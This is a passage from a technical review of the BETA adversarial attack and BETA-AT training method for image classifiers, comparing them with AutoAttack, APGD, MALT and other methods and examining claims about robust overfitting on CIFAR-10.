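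BETA and AutoAttack differ in their objective, optimiser, number of steps and number of attacks, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible for BETA's speed or for the close agreement between their results. To isolate the objective, an evaluator would run the same optimiser for the same number of steps and change only the loss. To compare speed fairly, the evaluator would plot robust accuracy against computation for both attacks, since stopping any attack early makes it faster. Robey and colleagues report neither test, and they give no running time for 30-step targeted APGD, BETA's closest rival in their table.

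### Defences that mask gradients

All nine models are wide residual networks from papers on adversarial training, which makes a network more robust without hiding its gradients. On networks like these, a targeted attack on logit differences finds nearly every adversarial example that AutoAttack finds. Independent results from Melis and colleagues support this, since targeted FAB and Square Attack together added at most 0.2 points to the share of images fooled on each of their three ordinary robust models.

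The result was very different on their fourth model, a defence that relies on obfuscated gradients. The two APGD attacks fooled the model on 75.6% of the images and targeted FAB added none, but Square Attack raised the total to 86.5%. A gradient attack used alone would have overestimated this model's robust accuracy by at least 10.9 points. Robey and colleagues didn't test BETA on any defence of this kind, so its agreement with AutoAttack on nine other models is weak evidence that it would be reliable on a new one.

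Targeted APGD, which closely resembles BETA, copes well with certain forms of gradient masking, and this gives some reason for optimism about BETA. On one of the defences that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD reduced accuracy from 93.52% to zero, while APGD on cross-entropy reduced it only to 89.48% and Square Attack to 35.82%. Across their 49 models, targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest shortfall was 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 59 for targeted FAB and 70 for Square Attack. But an error of 12 points is still far larger than the usual gap between neighbours on a leaderboard.

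AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It gave a robust accuracy of 18.50% for the discontinuous defence by Xiao and colleagues, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke that defence almost completely with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a particular defence. In all, they broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

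Random defences are a simple example. If a classifier adds random noise to its computations, the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it, and a single gradient may point in a useless direction. The attacker can average many gradients at the same point instead, and AutoAttack has a separate version that averages 20 at each step. One random defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, which Croce and Hein's attacks reduced to 26.3% with this averaging. BETA has no such averaging, though it would be easy to add.

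Since September 2021, AutoAttack has also included checks that warn users when its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. For example, it warns them if the classifier's outputs are random, or if Square Attack succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed. Anyone using BETA alone has to make these checks separately.

### Attacks since BETA

Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed for evaluation and has improved the estimates themselves only very slightly. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity asked whether a single search that accepts any wrong class could replace separate searches for each class. Their Variant A computes the first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from the DLR loss.

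On model 2 in the table above, 100 steps of APGD lowered robust accuracy to 70.28% with cross-entropy and to 68.23% with DLR. Robey and colleagues' table lacks a controlled comparison like this one, which supports their view that cross-entropy is a poor objective for an attacker. But Variant A, which uses cross-entropy for the first step and DLR afterwards, lowered robust accuracy to 67.67%, so cross-entropy gave a better first step than DLR did. Using DLR first and cross-entropy afterwards lowered it only to 69.55%. A single gradient may matter so much because APGD's first step is very large.

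Variant A+ adds a few preliminary steps that push the image away from an unlikely class, the tenth most likely at each step. It then continues with DLR. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested it on three of the nine models, both alone and together with 100-step targeted APGD:

| Model | BETA | AutoAttack | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD, 100 steps | Variant A+ and targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. WRN-70-16 | 70.78 | 70.69 | 70.74 | 70.73 | 70.65 |
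| 2. WRN-28-10 | 67.37 | 67.31 | 67.44 | 67.29 | 67.25 |
| 5. WRN-A4 | 65.88 | 65.79 | 65.89 | 65.82 | 65.75 |

The figures for BETA and AutoAttack come from Robey and colleagues, so small differences may be due to random starts or software versions. Still, Variant A+ came within 0.07 points of BETA on all three models and was slightly stronger on the first. It used about 100 gradients per image on the first two models, compared with BETA's 270, although it used five restarts on the third. On model 2 it took 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938. Searching for each class separately therefore reliably produces a strong attack, but other methods apparently can too.

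The estimates in the last column are also 0.04 to 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. AutoAttack therefore missed a few adversarial examples even on these models, so the gap between BETA and AutoAttack slightly understates BETA's error.

Another approach combines several losses in the same attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe one example, MOS-Attack (2025), which treats the losses as separate objectives and optimises them at the same time. Their own method is simpler because it uses the losses one after another.

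MALT, the attack that Melamed and colleagues proposed, improves the choice of target classes. AutoAttack ranks the classes by their logits alone, whereas MALT also considers how quickly each class can catch up with the correct one. For each wrong class j, it computes

$$\frac{f_\theta(x)_y - f_\theta(x)_j}{\|\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_j - \nabla_x f_\theta(x)_y\|}$$

and targets the classes with the lowest values first. The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator shows how fast a change in the image can close it. For a linear classifier, the ratio is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the point where the two classes tie.

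In the two-pixel example used earlier to illustrate BETA, class 2 trails the correct class by 0.5 and class 3 by 0.8, but only class 3 can overtake it. Dividing each gap by the length of its margin's gradient (3.16 for class 2 and 7.21 for class 3) gives 0.16 for class 2 and 0.11 for class 3, so MALT would try class 3 first and find the adversarial example.

Melamed and colleagues compute this ratio for the 100 most likely classes and run targeted APGD on the best nine. On five ImageNet models, this gave robust accuracies 0.02 to 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack's and was about five times faster. On the 5,000 test images, 0.06 points is three images. In one case, MALT succeeded with a class ranked 52nd by its logit. On four CIFAR-100 models, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 points lower than AutoAttack's, and MALT was about 3.5 times faster. Random variation between APGD runs can affect differences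 this small, so on CIFAR-100 Melamed and colleagues counted only images on which MALT fooled the model with a class outside AutoAttack's nine.

MALT adds little on CIFAR-10, where nine targets already include every wrong class. It could be more useful for extending BETA to ImageNet. Choosing nine classes with MALT would reduce the number of gradients per image from 29,970 to 270, plus about 100 for the ranking. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

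These newer attacks have changed the best models' measured robust accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, while better training has raised it by several points. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation in October 2020, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity were still using RobustBench models as test cases in 2026. When Croce and Hein stopped updating their own CIFAR-10 table in 2021, its top entry had a robust accuracy of 65.88% under AutoAttack. The best model in Robey and colleagues' comparison has 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, the top entry in the old table had 36.88%, while the most robust RobustBench model in the 2026 study had 44.31% under the strongest combination of attacks tested.

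### A procedure for a trustworthy evaluation

1. **Fix the conditions.** State the norm, the budget and the test images, and give the accuracy on unaltered images. Use the whole test set if differences of less than a point matter.
2. **Start with a cheap targeted attack.** BETA, targeted APGD and Variant A+ are all suitable on CIFAR-10. With hundreds of classes, use MALT to choose the targets. Save every altered image, confirm that it lies within the budget, and run the classifier on it again.
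3. **Run AutoAttack on the images that remain.** Use the standard version for an ordinary classifier and the version with averaged gradients for a random one. Follow up any warning from the automatic checks.
4. **Increase the effort.** Double the number of steps, then add restarts, until the number of fooled images stops rising.
5. **Design an adaptive attack if the defence is unusual.** This applies to any defence that adds randomness, processes the image before classifying it or makes gradients hard to compute. It also applies whenever Square Attack fools images that the gradient attacks missed.
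6. **Report the combined result.** Count an image as robust only if it withstood every attack. Name the software and its version, and give the loss, steps, targets and restarts for each attack. If two classifiers differ by only a tenth of a point, repeat the evaluation with other random seeds before ranking them.

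## How to train a classifier with BETA-AT

BETA-AT keeps the loop of ordinary adversarial training and puts BETA in the place of PGD. Robey and colleagues give it as Algorithm 2:

1. Draw a training image x with its label y.
2. Run BETA for a set number of steps with the current weights to find a perturbation η*.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered image, L(θ) = ℓ(f_θ(x + η*), y).
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the weights, and let an optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent take one step that lowers L.
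5. Repeat with the next image.

The pseudocode draws one image per update, while the text of the paper describes small batches, which is the usual practice.

Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with their usual budget (8/255) and step size (2/255). They ran BETA-AT with 5, 10 or 20 attack steps. In the runs they plot, they first cut the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They used a held-out validation set to pick the best checkpoint.

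### The cost of an update

With ten classes, ten-step BETA-AT computes 90 attack gradients per image, compared with 10 for ten-step PGD training. Each method also computes one gradient for the weights, which brings the totals to 91 and 11. An epoch of BETA-AT therefore takes about eight times as much computation. As in evaluation, the attack's computation is proportional to the number of wrong classes, unless the trainer limits the search to the most likely ones.

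An evaluator can skip the remaining searches as soon as one succeeds. Doing this in training would preserve the upper bound on the robust error if the attack were otherwise exact, but the perturbation would no longer be the one with the largest margin.

Robey and colleagues plot speed against accuracy for BETA-AT, PGD training and TRADES, each with 5, 10 and 20 attack steps. They measure robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at the best and last checkpoints. They conclude that BETA-AT is "significantly more resource intensive" than the other two methods but tends to outperform them, especially in how little accuracy it loses between the two checkpoints. In *A message to the AC*, a set of draft replies to the paper's reviewers, they had described the extra computation as "slightly longer epochs". The paper's description better fits the number of gradients BETA-AT computes.

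The plot can't show which method is better for the same amount of computation. Even the BETA-AT run with the fewest steps, five, needs 46 gradients per image, more than twice the 21 needed by the PGD run with the most steps, 20. A fair comparison for ten-step BETA-AT would be a PGD run with about 90 steps, or one with nine restarts of ten steps.

### When the defender can treat the perturbation as fixed

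In step 4, the defender differentiates the loss with the attack η* held fixed, even though η* depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem explains why ordinary adversarial training can usually ignore this dependence.

Let g(θ) be the largest loss that the attacker can reach, and let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach it. If the loss is smooth in θ and the budget is a closed, bounded set, then the slope of g in a direction γ is

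$$D_\gamma\, g(\theta) = \max_{\eta \in S^\star(\theta)} \langle \gamma,\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, \eta) \rangle$$

If only one perturbation reaches the maximum, this formula reduces to the ordinary gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The defender can then run the attack, hold the resulting perturbation fixed, and differentiate the loss.

In a corollary, Mądry and colleagues made the stronger claim that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction, as long as it isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this by showing that a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Latorre and Cevher co-wrote both that paper and the BETA paper.

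Suppose a classifier has two weights, a and b, and two perturbations tie for the worst loss at a = b = 0. Near that point, their losses are 2a + b and −a + b, plus a shared constant. The gradient at the first perturbation is (2, 1). A gradient descent step of size t moves the weights to (−2t, −t), which lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by t. The worst-case loss therefore rises by t, however small t is.

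A better direction is (0, 1), which mixes one third of the first gradient with two thirds of the second. A step against this mixture lowers both losses equally. Latorre and colleagues built their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi finds several adversarial examples for an image and looks for the best combination of their gradients.

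Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but restarted attacks end at different perturbations with similar losses, as Cevher's slides also show. These near-ties cause a similar problem when the defender takes steps of ordinary size. Even so, Latorre and colleagues concede that PGD training does better than DDi on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two standard components, and that current theory can't explain why.

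Danskin's theorem also requires an exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD for this reason, although training with PGD works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the search stops at a point where the loss is flat but not maximal. The gradient for the weights is then zero, so training can't proceed.

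### The term that Algorithm 2 leaves out

In BETA-AT, even an exact and unique maximiser doesn't justify holding η* fixed. Write η*(θ) for the attacker's response to the weights. By the chain rule, the full gradient of the defender's loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(\theta, \eta^\star(\theta)) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, \eta^\star) + \Big(\frac{d\eta^\star}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\eta\, \ell(\theta, \eta^\star)$$

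provided that η* changes smoothly with θ. In a zero-sum game, the second term is zero. The perturbation already maximises the defender's loss, so a tiny allowed movement can't change that loss to first order. The attacker in BETA-AT maximises the margin instead, and moving η* slightly may well raise or lower the cross-entropy. Algorithm 2 computes only the first term.

The shop from the introduction, whose customer buys q = 10 − p at a price of p, sets the wrong price if it treats q as fixed. The derivative of its revenue pq is then q, which is positive as long as the shop sells anything, so it keeps raising the price until it charges 10 and sells nothing. The full derivative also includes the customer's response, p · dq/dp = −p, which makes it 10 − 2p. That is zero at the best price, 5.

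*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the response dη*/dθ the implicit gradient and treats it as the "fingerprint" of a bilevel problem. Its method, Fast-BAT, replaces the attacker's problem with a simpler smooth one whose implicit gradient has an explicit formula, and includes the extra term in each update. The term arises for a different reason in Fast-BAT, since a perturbation that solves the simplified problem generally doesn't maximise the original loss, even if both players use cross-entropy.

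On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, Fast-BAT reached 45.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.87% for Fast-AT, which trains on a single sign step. An epoch took 61 seconds with Fast-BAT and 23 with Fast-AT. Fast-BAT also drops the sign operation from the attack, so the implicit gradient may not explain the whole improvement.

Suppose BETA has found an exact maximiser under an ℓ∞ budget. Most colour values may then be at the edge of the budget, with the margin's gradient still pointing outwards. A tiny change in the weights won't reverse its direction, so these values stay where they are, and only the other values can contribute to the term missing from BETA-AT.

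Only colour values strictly inside the budget can respond. At these values, the gradient of the chosen class's margin is zero, since otherwise the attacker could do better. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of all the margins' gradients, so only the other wrong classes contribute to it there. The missing term should therefore be small when most colour values are at the edge of the budget, or when one wrong class has nearly all the probability not assigned to the correct class, and it disappears when there are only two classes. Robey and colleagues don't measure this term, but they suggest trying more sophisticated bilevel methods in future work.

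### One weight trained both ways

A small example shows how the attacker's objective can determine whether training succeeds. As in the earlier example it adapts, the perturbation is a single number η between −1 and 1, and there are three wrong classes. The negative margin is θη − 1 for class 2, where θ is the only weight that training can change, and −0.9η − 1 for classes 3 and 4. The classifier is robust on this image as long as θ is between −1 and 1.

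Let training start at θ = 0.95, where the classifier is already robust:

| Perturbation | Largest negative margin | Cross-entropy | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | −0.05 | 0.81 | lowers θ |
| η = −1 | −0.10 | 1.08 | raises θ |

In standard adversarial training, a perfect attacker picks η = −1 because the cross-entropy is higher there. The defender responds by raising θ, which soon passes 1. Class 2 then beats the correct class at η = 1, so the classifier is no longer robust. Training continues until the two perturbations have the same loss, at θ ≈ 1.47. This minimises the worst-case cross-entropy, but class 2 now leads by 0.47 at η = 1.

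BETA picks η = 1 because it gives the larger margin, so the defender lowers θ. At θ = 0.9, both perturbations give a margin of −0.1. Below that value, BETA switches to η = −1, and the next update raises θ. With small steps, θ stays near 0.9 and the classifier remains robust.

This example supports Limitation II better than the argument Robey and colleagues give, because it shows how the misaligned attack leads to a worse classifier. But the example is contrived. The scores of two wrong classes have to rise in the same direction while a third rises in the opposite direction, and all three have to be close to the correct class's score. The defender also has only one weight, whereas a real network could lower all three margins at once.

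In the example, the defender's loss also jumps from 0.79 to 1.08 when θ falls through 0.9, because the perturbation switches to one with an equal margin but a higher cross-entropy. In the standard problem, the worst-case loss changes continuously with the weights. The missing gradient term wouldn't help at such a jump, because the perturbation stays at one end of its range until it switches, so the term is zero on both sides of 0.9.

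### SBETA-AT, the smoothed variant

BETA-AT computes nine perturbations per image on CIFAR-10 and throws eight away. Robey and colleagues propose a variant, SBETA-AT, that trains on all of them. It weights the loss at each perturbation by a softmax of the margins:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{j \neq y} \lambda_j\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta_j), y), \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{e^{\mu M_\theta(x+\eta_j,\, y)_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{\mu M_\theta(x+\eta_k,\, y)_k}}$$

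The constant μ controls how strongly the largest margin dominates. In the two-pixel example, BETA's searches ended with margins of −0.17 and 0.14. The weights are 0.42 and 0.58 with μ = 1, and 0.04 and 0.96 with μ = 10. As μ grows, SBETA-AT approaches BETA-AT. Its attack takes the same amount of computation as BETA-AT's, but each update needs nine weight gradients instead of one, so the total for ten attack steps rises only from 91 gradients to 99.

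The weights λ depend on θ, and the printed algorithm differentiates all of L(θ), including these weights. SBETA-AT therefore accounts for how the attacker shifts between classes as θ changes, but still holds each perturbation fixed. This shift is gradual, which removes the jump that occurs when BETA-AT switches from one class to another.

Robey and colleagues derive the softmax weights by adding an entropy term to the attacker's maximum over classes. This turns the maximum into a log-sum-exp, which they describe as a lower bound on the original objective. The inequality they print is reversed. Entropy is never negative, so adding it can only raise the maximum:

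$$\max_{j \neq y} M_j \;\le\; \frac1\mu \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\mu M_j} \;\le\; \max_{j \neq y} M_j + \frac{\log(K-1)}{\mu}$$

With μ = 1, the log-sum-exp of the margins −0.17 and 0.14 is 0.69. If both margins were −0.1, it would be 0.59, which is positive even though neither perturbation fools the classifier.

Robey and colleagues are wrong to argue from the supposed lower bound that the attacker keeps its guarantee of increasing the classification error. For μ = 1, if the attacker had to choose one perturbation for all classes, maximising this log-sum-exp would be the same as maximising cross-entropy, which equals the logarithm of 1 plus the same sum of exponentials. The smoothing would then bring back the misaligned attack that BETA was designed to replace.

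The algorithm avoids this because it searches for a separate perturbation for each class. The log-sum-exp rises with every margin, so it is still best to maximise each margin separately, as BETA does. Subtracting log(K − 1)/μ would also turn the log-sum-exp into a true lower bound without changing the softmax weights. The reversed inequality is therefore a mistake in the justification and doesn't affect the training procedure.

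However, averaging weakens the defender's guarantee. Suppose that one of the nine searches reaches a margin of 0.1, the other eight stop at −3, and the remaining wrong classes have negligible scores at each perturbation. The base-2 loss is 1.07 at the adversarial example and 0.07 at each of the others. With μ = 1, the weighted average is 0.81, although the robust error on this image is 1. The SBETA-AT objective is therefore not an upper bound on the robust error, even with an exact attacker. A large μ makes the shortfall small. Robey and colleagues report no results for SBETA-AT, so we don't know whether it makes better use of the computation.

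### Accuracy at the best checkpoint

Robey and colleagues compare BETA-AT with PGD training and two popular variants of it. TRADES trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when the attack changes the predicted probabilities. MART gives extra weight to images that the classifier misclassifies or nearly misclassifies without an attack. The table shows percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images at the best checkpoint. The next section covers the last checkpoints, where BETA-AT has its clearest advantage.

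| Training method | Attack gradients per image | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD | Ten-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71 | 45.91 | 43.64 | 44.36 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64 | 47.76 | 44.31 | 43.34 |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80 | 48.41 | 44.81 | 45.00 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02 | 43.94 | 42.62 | 41.44 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37 | 45.22 | 44.54 | 44.32 |
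| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11 | 49.20 | 46.91 | 45.27 |

When both use ten steps, BETA-AT and PGD training differ by only four images in 10,000 under APGD, and BETA-AT is 1.66 points more accurate on unaltered images. Each network does better against the kind of attack it trained on. The PGD-trained network leads by 0.69 points under 40-step PGD, and the BETA-trained network leads by 0.90 points under BETA. BETA-AT's lowest accuracy under any attack in the paper is slightly higher, at 44.32% compared with 43.64% for PGD training.

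Twenty-step BETA-AT has the highest robust accuracy in the table under all three attacks. Under APGD, it beats TRADES by 1.93 points and MART by 0.27, and it is also more accurate than both on unaltered images. But it uses twice as many steps as they do and 18 times as many attack gradients. Going from 5 to 20 steps lowers BETA-AT's accuracy on unaltered images by 4.91 points and raises its accuracy under APGD by 3.83. Comparing 20-step BETA-AT with a ten-step method therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of a stronger training attack.

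The table has no error bars, but Zhang and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks ten times, which gives some idea of the likely variation. With the 8/255 budget, the standard deviation between runs was 0.12 to 0.24 points on unaltered images and 0.12 to 0.27 under AutoAttack, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of up to about 0.4 points. Their network and training schedule were different, but if the noise is similar, the gaps of 0.04 and 0.27 points under APGD are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain of 1.66 points on unaltered images is probably more than chance.

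That gain could still come from the training set-up. Robey (2024) reports other CIFAR-10 runs of the same baselines in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. PGD training reached 84.38% accuracy on unaltered images, 0.67 points more than in the BETA paper, and MART reached 81.54%, 2.74 points more. These differences are comparable to the advantage of BETA-AT, so the settings of each baseline matter as much as the choice between methods.

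Robey and colleagues claim only that BETA-AT performs "comparably" to the baselines when early stopping selects the checkpoint, and the table supports this. Anyone who already keeps a validation set and saves the best checkpoint can get about the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from PGD training, with roughly an eighth of the computation.

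## How to tell whether robust overfitting is gone

Robey and colleagues report that BETA-AT "eliminates robust overfitting". They take this as a sign that overfitting is "an artifact of the use of improper surrogates". Their measurements support the claim that overfitting disappeared in their experiment much better than they support this explanation for it.

### Measuring the drop

Rice and colleagues trained networks with ten-step PGD on several datasets and continued well past the usual stopping point. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. They recorded the highest robust test accuracy of any checkpoint and its average over the last five epochs. SVHN in the table is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

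| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best (%) | End of training (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet drop is the least certain, because accuracy over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost 9 points. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so no one could have detected robust overfitting from that measure alone.

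These experiments suggest measuring robust overfitting as robust accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust accuracy at the last one. But Rice and colleagues' runs show that this measure can mislead in both directions.

The measured drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last can be too high, because the best checkpoint's accuracy is the maximum of many noisy values. In one experiment that added 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels, the drop was 6.9 points even though the learning curve was roughly flat, because robust accuracy varied over a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch. Robey and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing the best checkpoint on separate validation images.

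A small drop can also result from a short training schedule or heavy regularization. TRADES showed no drop on a small network with its default schedule, which ends after 100 epochs. FGSM training with a carefully chosen 50-epoch schedule finished at about the same accuracy as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. A heavy penalty on the size of the weights removed the drop by keeping both training and test accuracy low. So a small drop is evidence that robust overfitting is gone only if training continued long after the learning rate fell and the peak accuracy is still competitive.

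### The drop in the BETA experiments

Robey and colleagues plot learning curves for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with ten-step PGD and one with ten-step BETA-AT. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's test accuracy spikes after the learning rate falls at epoch 100 and then declines. They report no such decline for the BETA-trained network. Their main table gives accuracies at the best and last checkpoints, from which we can compute the drops, in percentage points:

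| Training method | 10-step PGD | 40-step PGD | 10-step BETA | APGD | Lowest figure at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 6.84 | 6.46 | 3.43 | 1.74 | 4.19 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 5.54 | 4.84 | 3.34 | 2.01 | 2.37 |
| MART, 10 steps | 7.96 | 6.86 | 3.59 | 2.10 | 3.69 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 0.80 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
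| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 1.29 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column shows the difference between the two checkpoints in their lowest accuracy under any attack. This lowest accuracy is the best available estimate of robust accuracy, and for the PGD-trained network it falls from 43.64% to 39.45%.

The largest drop for any version of BETA-AT, 1.38 points, is smaller than the smallest drop for any of the three baselines, 1.74. The effect in this experiment is therefore hard to dismiss, whichever attack is used. "Eliminates" fairly describes the result for the ten-step version, whose drops amount to 18 to 28 images in 10,000, but slightly overstates it for the five-step and twenty-step versions, which lose more than a point under some attacks.

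At the end of training, BETA-AT's lead over the baselines depends heavily on the attack used for evaluation. The ten-step version leads PGD training by 5.55 points under 40-step PGD but by only 1.50 under APGD.

### Oddities in the table

The APGD column understates the drop for PGD training because APGD is suspiciously weak on the last PGD-trained checkpoint, as mentioned earlier. Accuracy under APGD there is 3.17 points higher than under 40-step PGD, so APGD missed adversarial examples for at least 317 images. At the best checkpoint, APGD is the stronger of the two attacks, as expected.

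Independent measurements also suggest that 1.74 points is too low. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and evaluated it with several attacks:

| Attack | Best (%) | Last (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.22 | 42.74 | 8.48 |
| Carlini–Wagner margin attack, 1,000 steps | 50.11 | 43.63 | 6.48 |
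| AutoAttack | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |

AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy at both checkpoints, so 5.90 points is probably the best estimate of the drop for that network. The drop is larger under PGD because PGD overestimates robustness more at the best checkpoint than at the last.

The 1,000-step margin attack is stronger than 1,000-step PGD on cross-entropy at the best checkpoint but weaker at the last. Dong and colleagues found the same reversal on SVHN, and Robey and colleagues' results also show it: BETA is stronger than 40-step PGD on the best PGD-trained checkpoint but weaker on the last. Margin attacks therefore seem to be relatively weaker against overfitted networks. That may partly explain why APGD did poorly, if Robey and colleagues ran it on the DLR loss, which is a rescaled margin. It can hardly be the full explanation, since the margin attack is only 0.89 points weaker at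 the last checkpoint in Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, compared with 3.17 here.

The row for FGSM training is even stranger. Its best checkpoint has an accuracy of 94.26% under FGSM but only 81.96% on unaltered images. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the image alone is an allowed perturbation, but FGSM doesn't test the unaltered image. It always moves every colour value by the full budget, and it uses the correct label to choose the direction. A network trained only on such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This is the most likely explanation for the 94.26%, although the table may contain a mistake.

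The same network's collapse from 42.64% to 1.5% under ten-step PGD is a different failure, catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a sudden collapse to nearly 0% under multi-step attacks after single-step training, whereas robust overfitting is a gradual decline after multi-step training. Rice and colleagues avoided the collapse by giving FGSM a smaller step, but their network still lost 6.1 points to robust overfitting. Comparisons with BETA-AT should leave out the FGSM row because its 41-point fall comes from the single-step attack.

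Two smaller anomalies show roughly how noisy these results are. The last TRADES checkpoint is 0.61 points more accurate under 40-step PGD than under ten-step PGD, and the last MART checkpoint is 0.43 points more accurate, though more steps of the same size should normally fool more images. So differences of half a point in this table, including most of the drops for BETA-AT, don't mean much.

The level of the PGD baseline matters more than any of these. Under ten-step PGD, Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network peaks at 46.74%, while Dong and colleagues' network reached 52.64% and a closely related ResNet-18 trained by Rice and colleagues reached 53.3%. Those last two groups chose their best checkpoints on the test set, but this can't explain a six-point gap, because Rice and colleagues still got 53.1% when they used validation images. Ten-step BETA-AT ends at 45.39% under the same kind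 of attack, barely above the 44.92% that Dong and colleagues' network fell to after overfitting. Differences in training settings may make the comparison unfair. But a network that never reaches 52% has less accuracy to lose to overfitting, so BETA-AT's flat curve would be more impressive if its accuracy were that high.

### From the missing drop to its cause

Even if the drop does vanish with BETA-AT, that would not show that cross-entropy caused it. BETA-AT replaces the attacker's objective, but it also gives the attacker nine times the computation and a different optimiser. Robey and colleagues report no run that changes only one of these. They also tested BETA-AT on only one dataset, architecture and budget.

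The theory doesn't predict the result either. The standard and bilevel objectives are defined as averages over the data distribution, but the algorithm averages over the training images. So even with exact attacks, the upper bounds derived earlier limit the robust error only on those images. Neither bound covers robust overfitting, which is a growing gap in robust error between training and test images under the same attack. Bounding that gap would require an analysis of how many training images BETA-AT needs, which Robey leaves for future work in his thesis.

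If using cross-entropy made the training attack return harmless perturbations, the network would never learn to resist the harmful ones, and a margin attack on the training images should find them. This is what happens in catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack on the training images exposes. Rice and colleagues point out that robust overfitting, by contrast, can't be detected on the training set, and they attribute it to generalisation rather than to the attack's strength.

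The size of the training loss is stronger evidence for the same point. As shown earlier, a classifier is right at every allowed perturbation if the largest cross-entropy within the budget is below 0.69. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tracked a ResNet-18 through ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40%. If PGD comes close to maximising cross-entropy, as Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest, these images have no adversarial examples for a better-aligned attack to find, so misalignment cannot be a problem for them. However, another group blames such low-loss images for robust overfitting, as described below.

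There is also direct evidence that cross-entropy alone isn't enough to produce the drop in robust test accuracy. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues ran ordinary PGD training with an attacker that maximised cross-entropy in every run. Robust test accuracy held steady to the end if they never lowered the learning rate, but overfitting began as soon as they lowered it, at whatever epoch.

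The flat curve counts in favour of Robey and colleagues because BETA-AT contains nothing designed to prevent overfitting, such as smoothing, extra data or a penalty on the weights. It is a real finding that needs an explanation. Several earlier papers on robust overfitting also propose causes and test them, although Robey and colleagues argue that earlier work only offered heuristics for reducing it and never identified a fundamental limitation of adversarial training as its cause.

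### Memorised labels and confident predictions

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the labels. Each label gives an image's class, say cat, a probability of 1, and adversarial training uses the same label for every perturbed version of the image. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a probability of 1 is too high for their worst perturbed versions. The network can fit these labels only by memorising the images.

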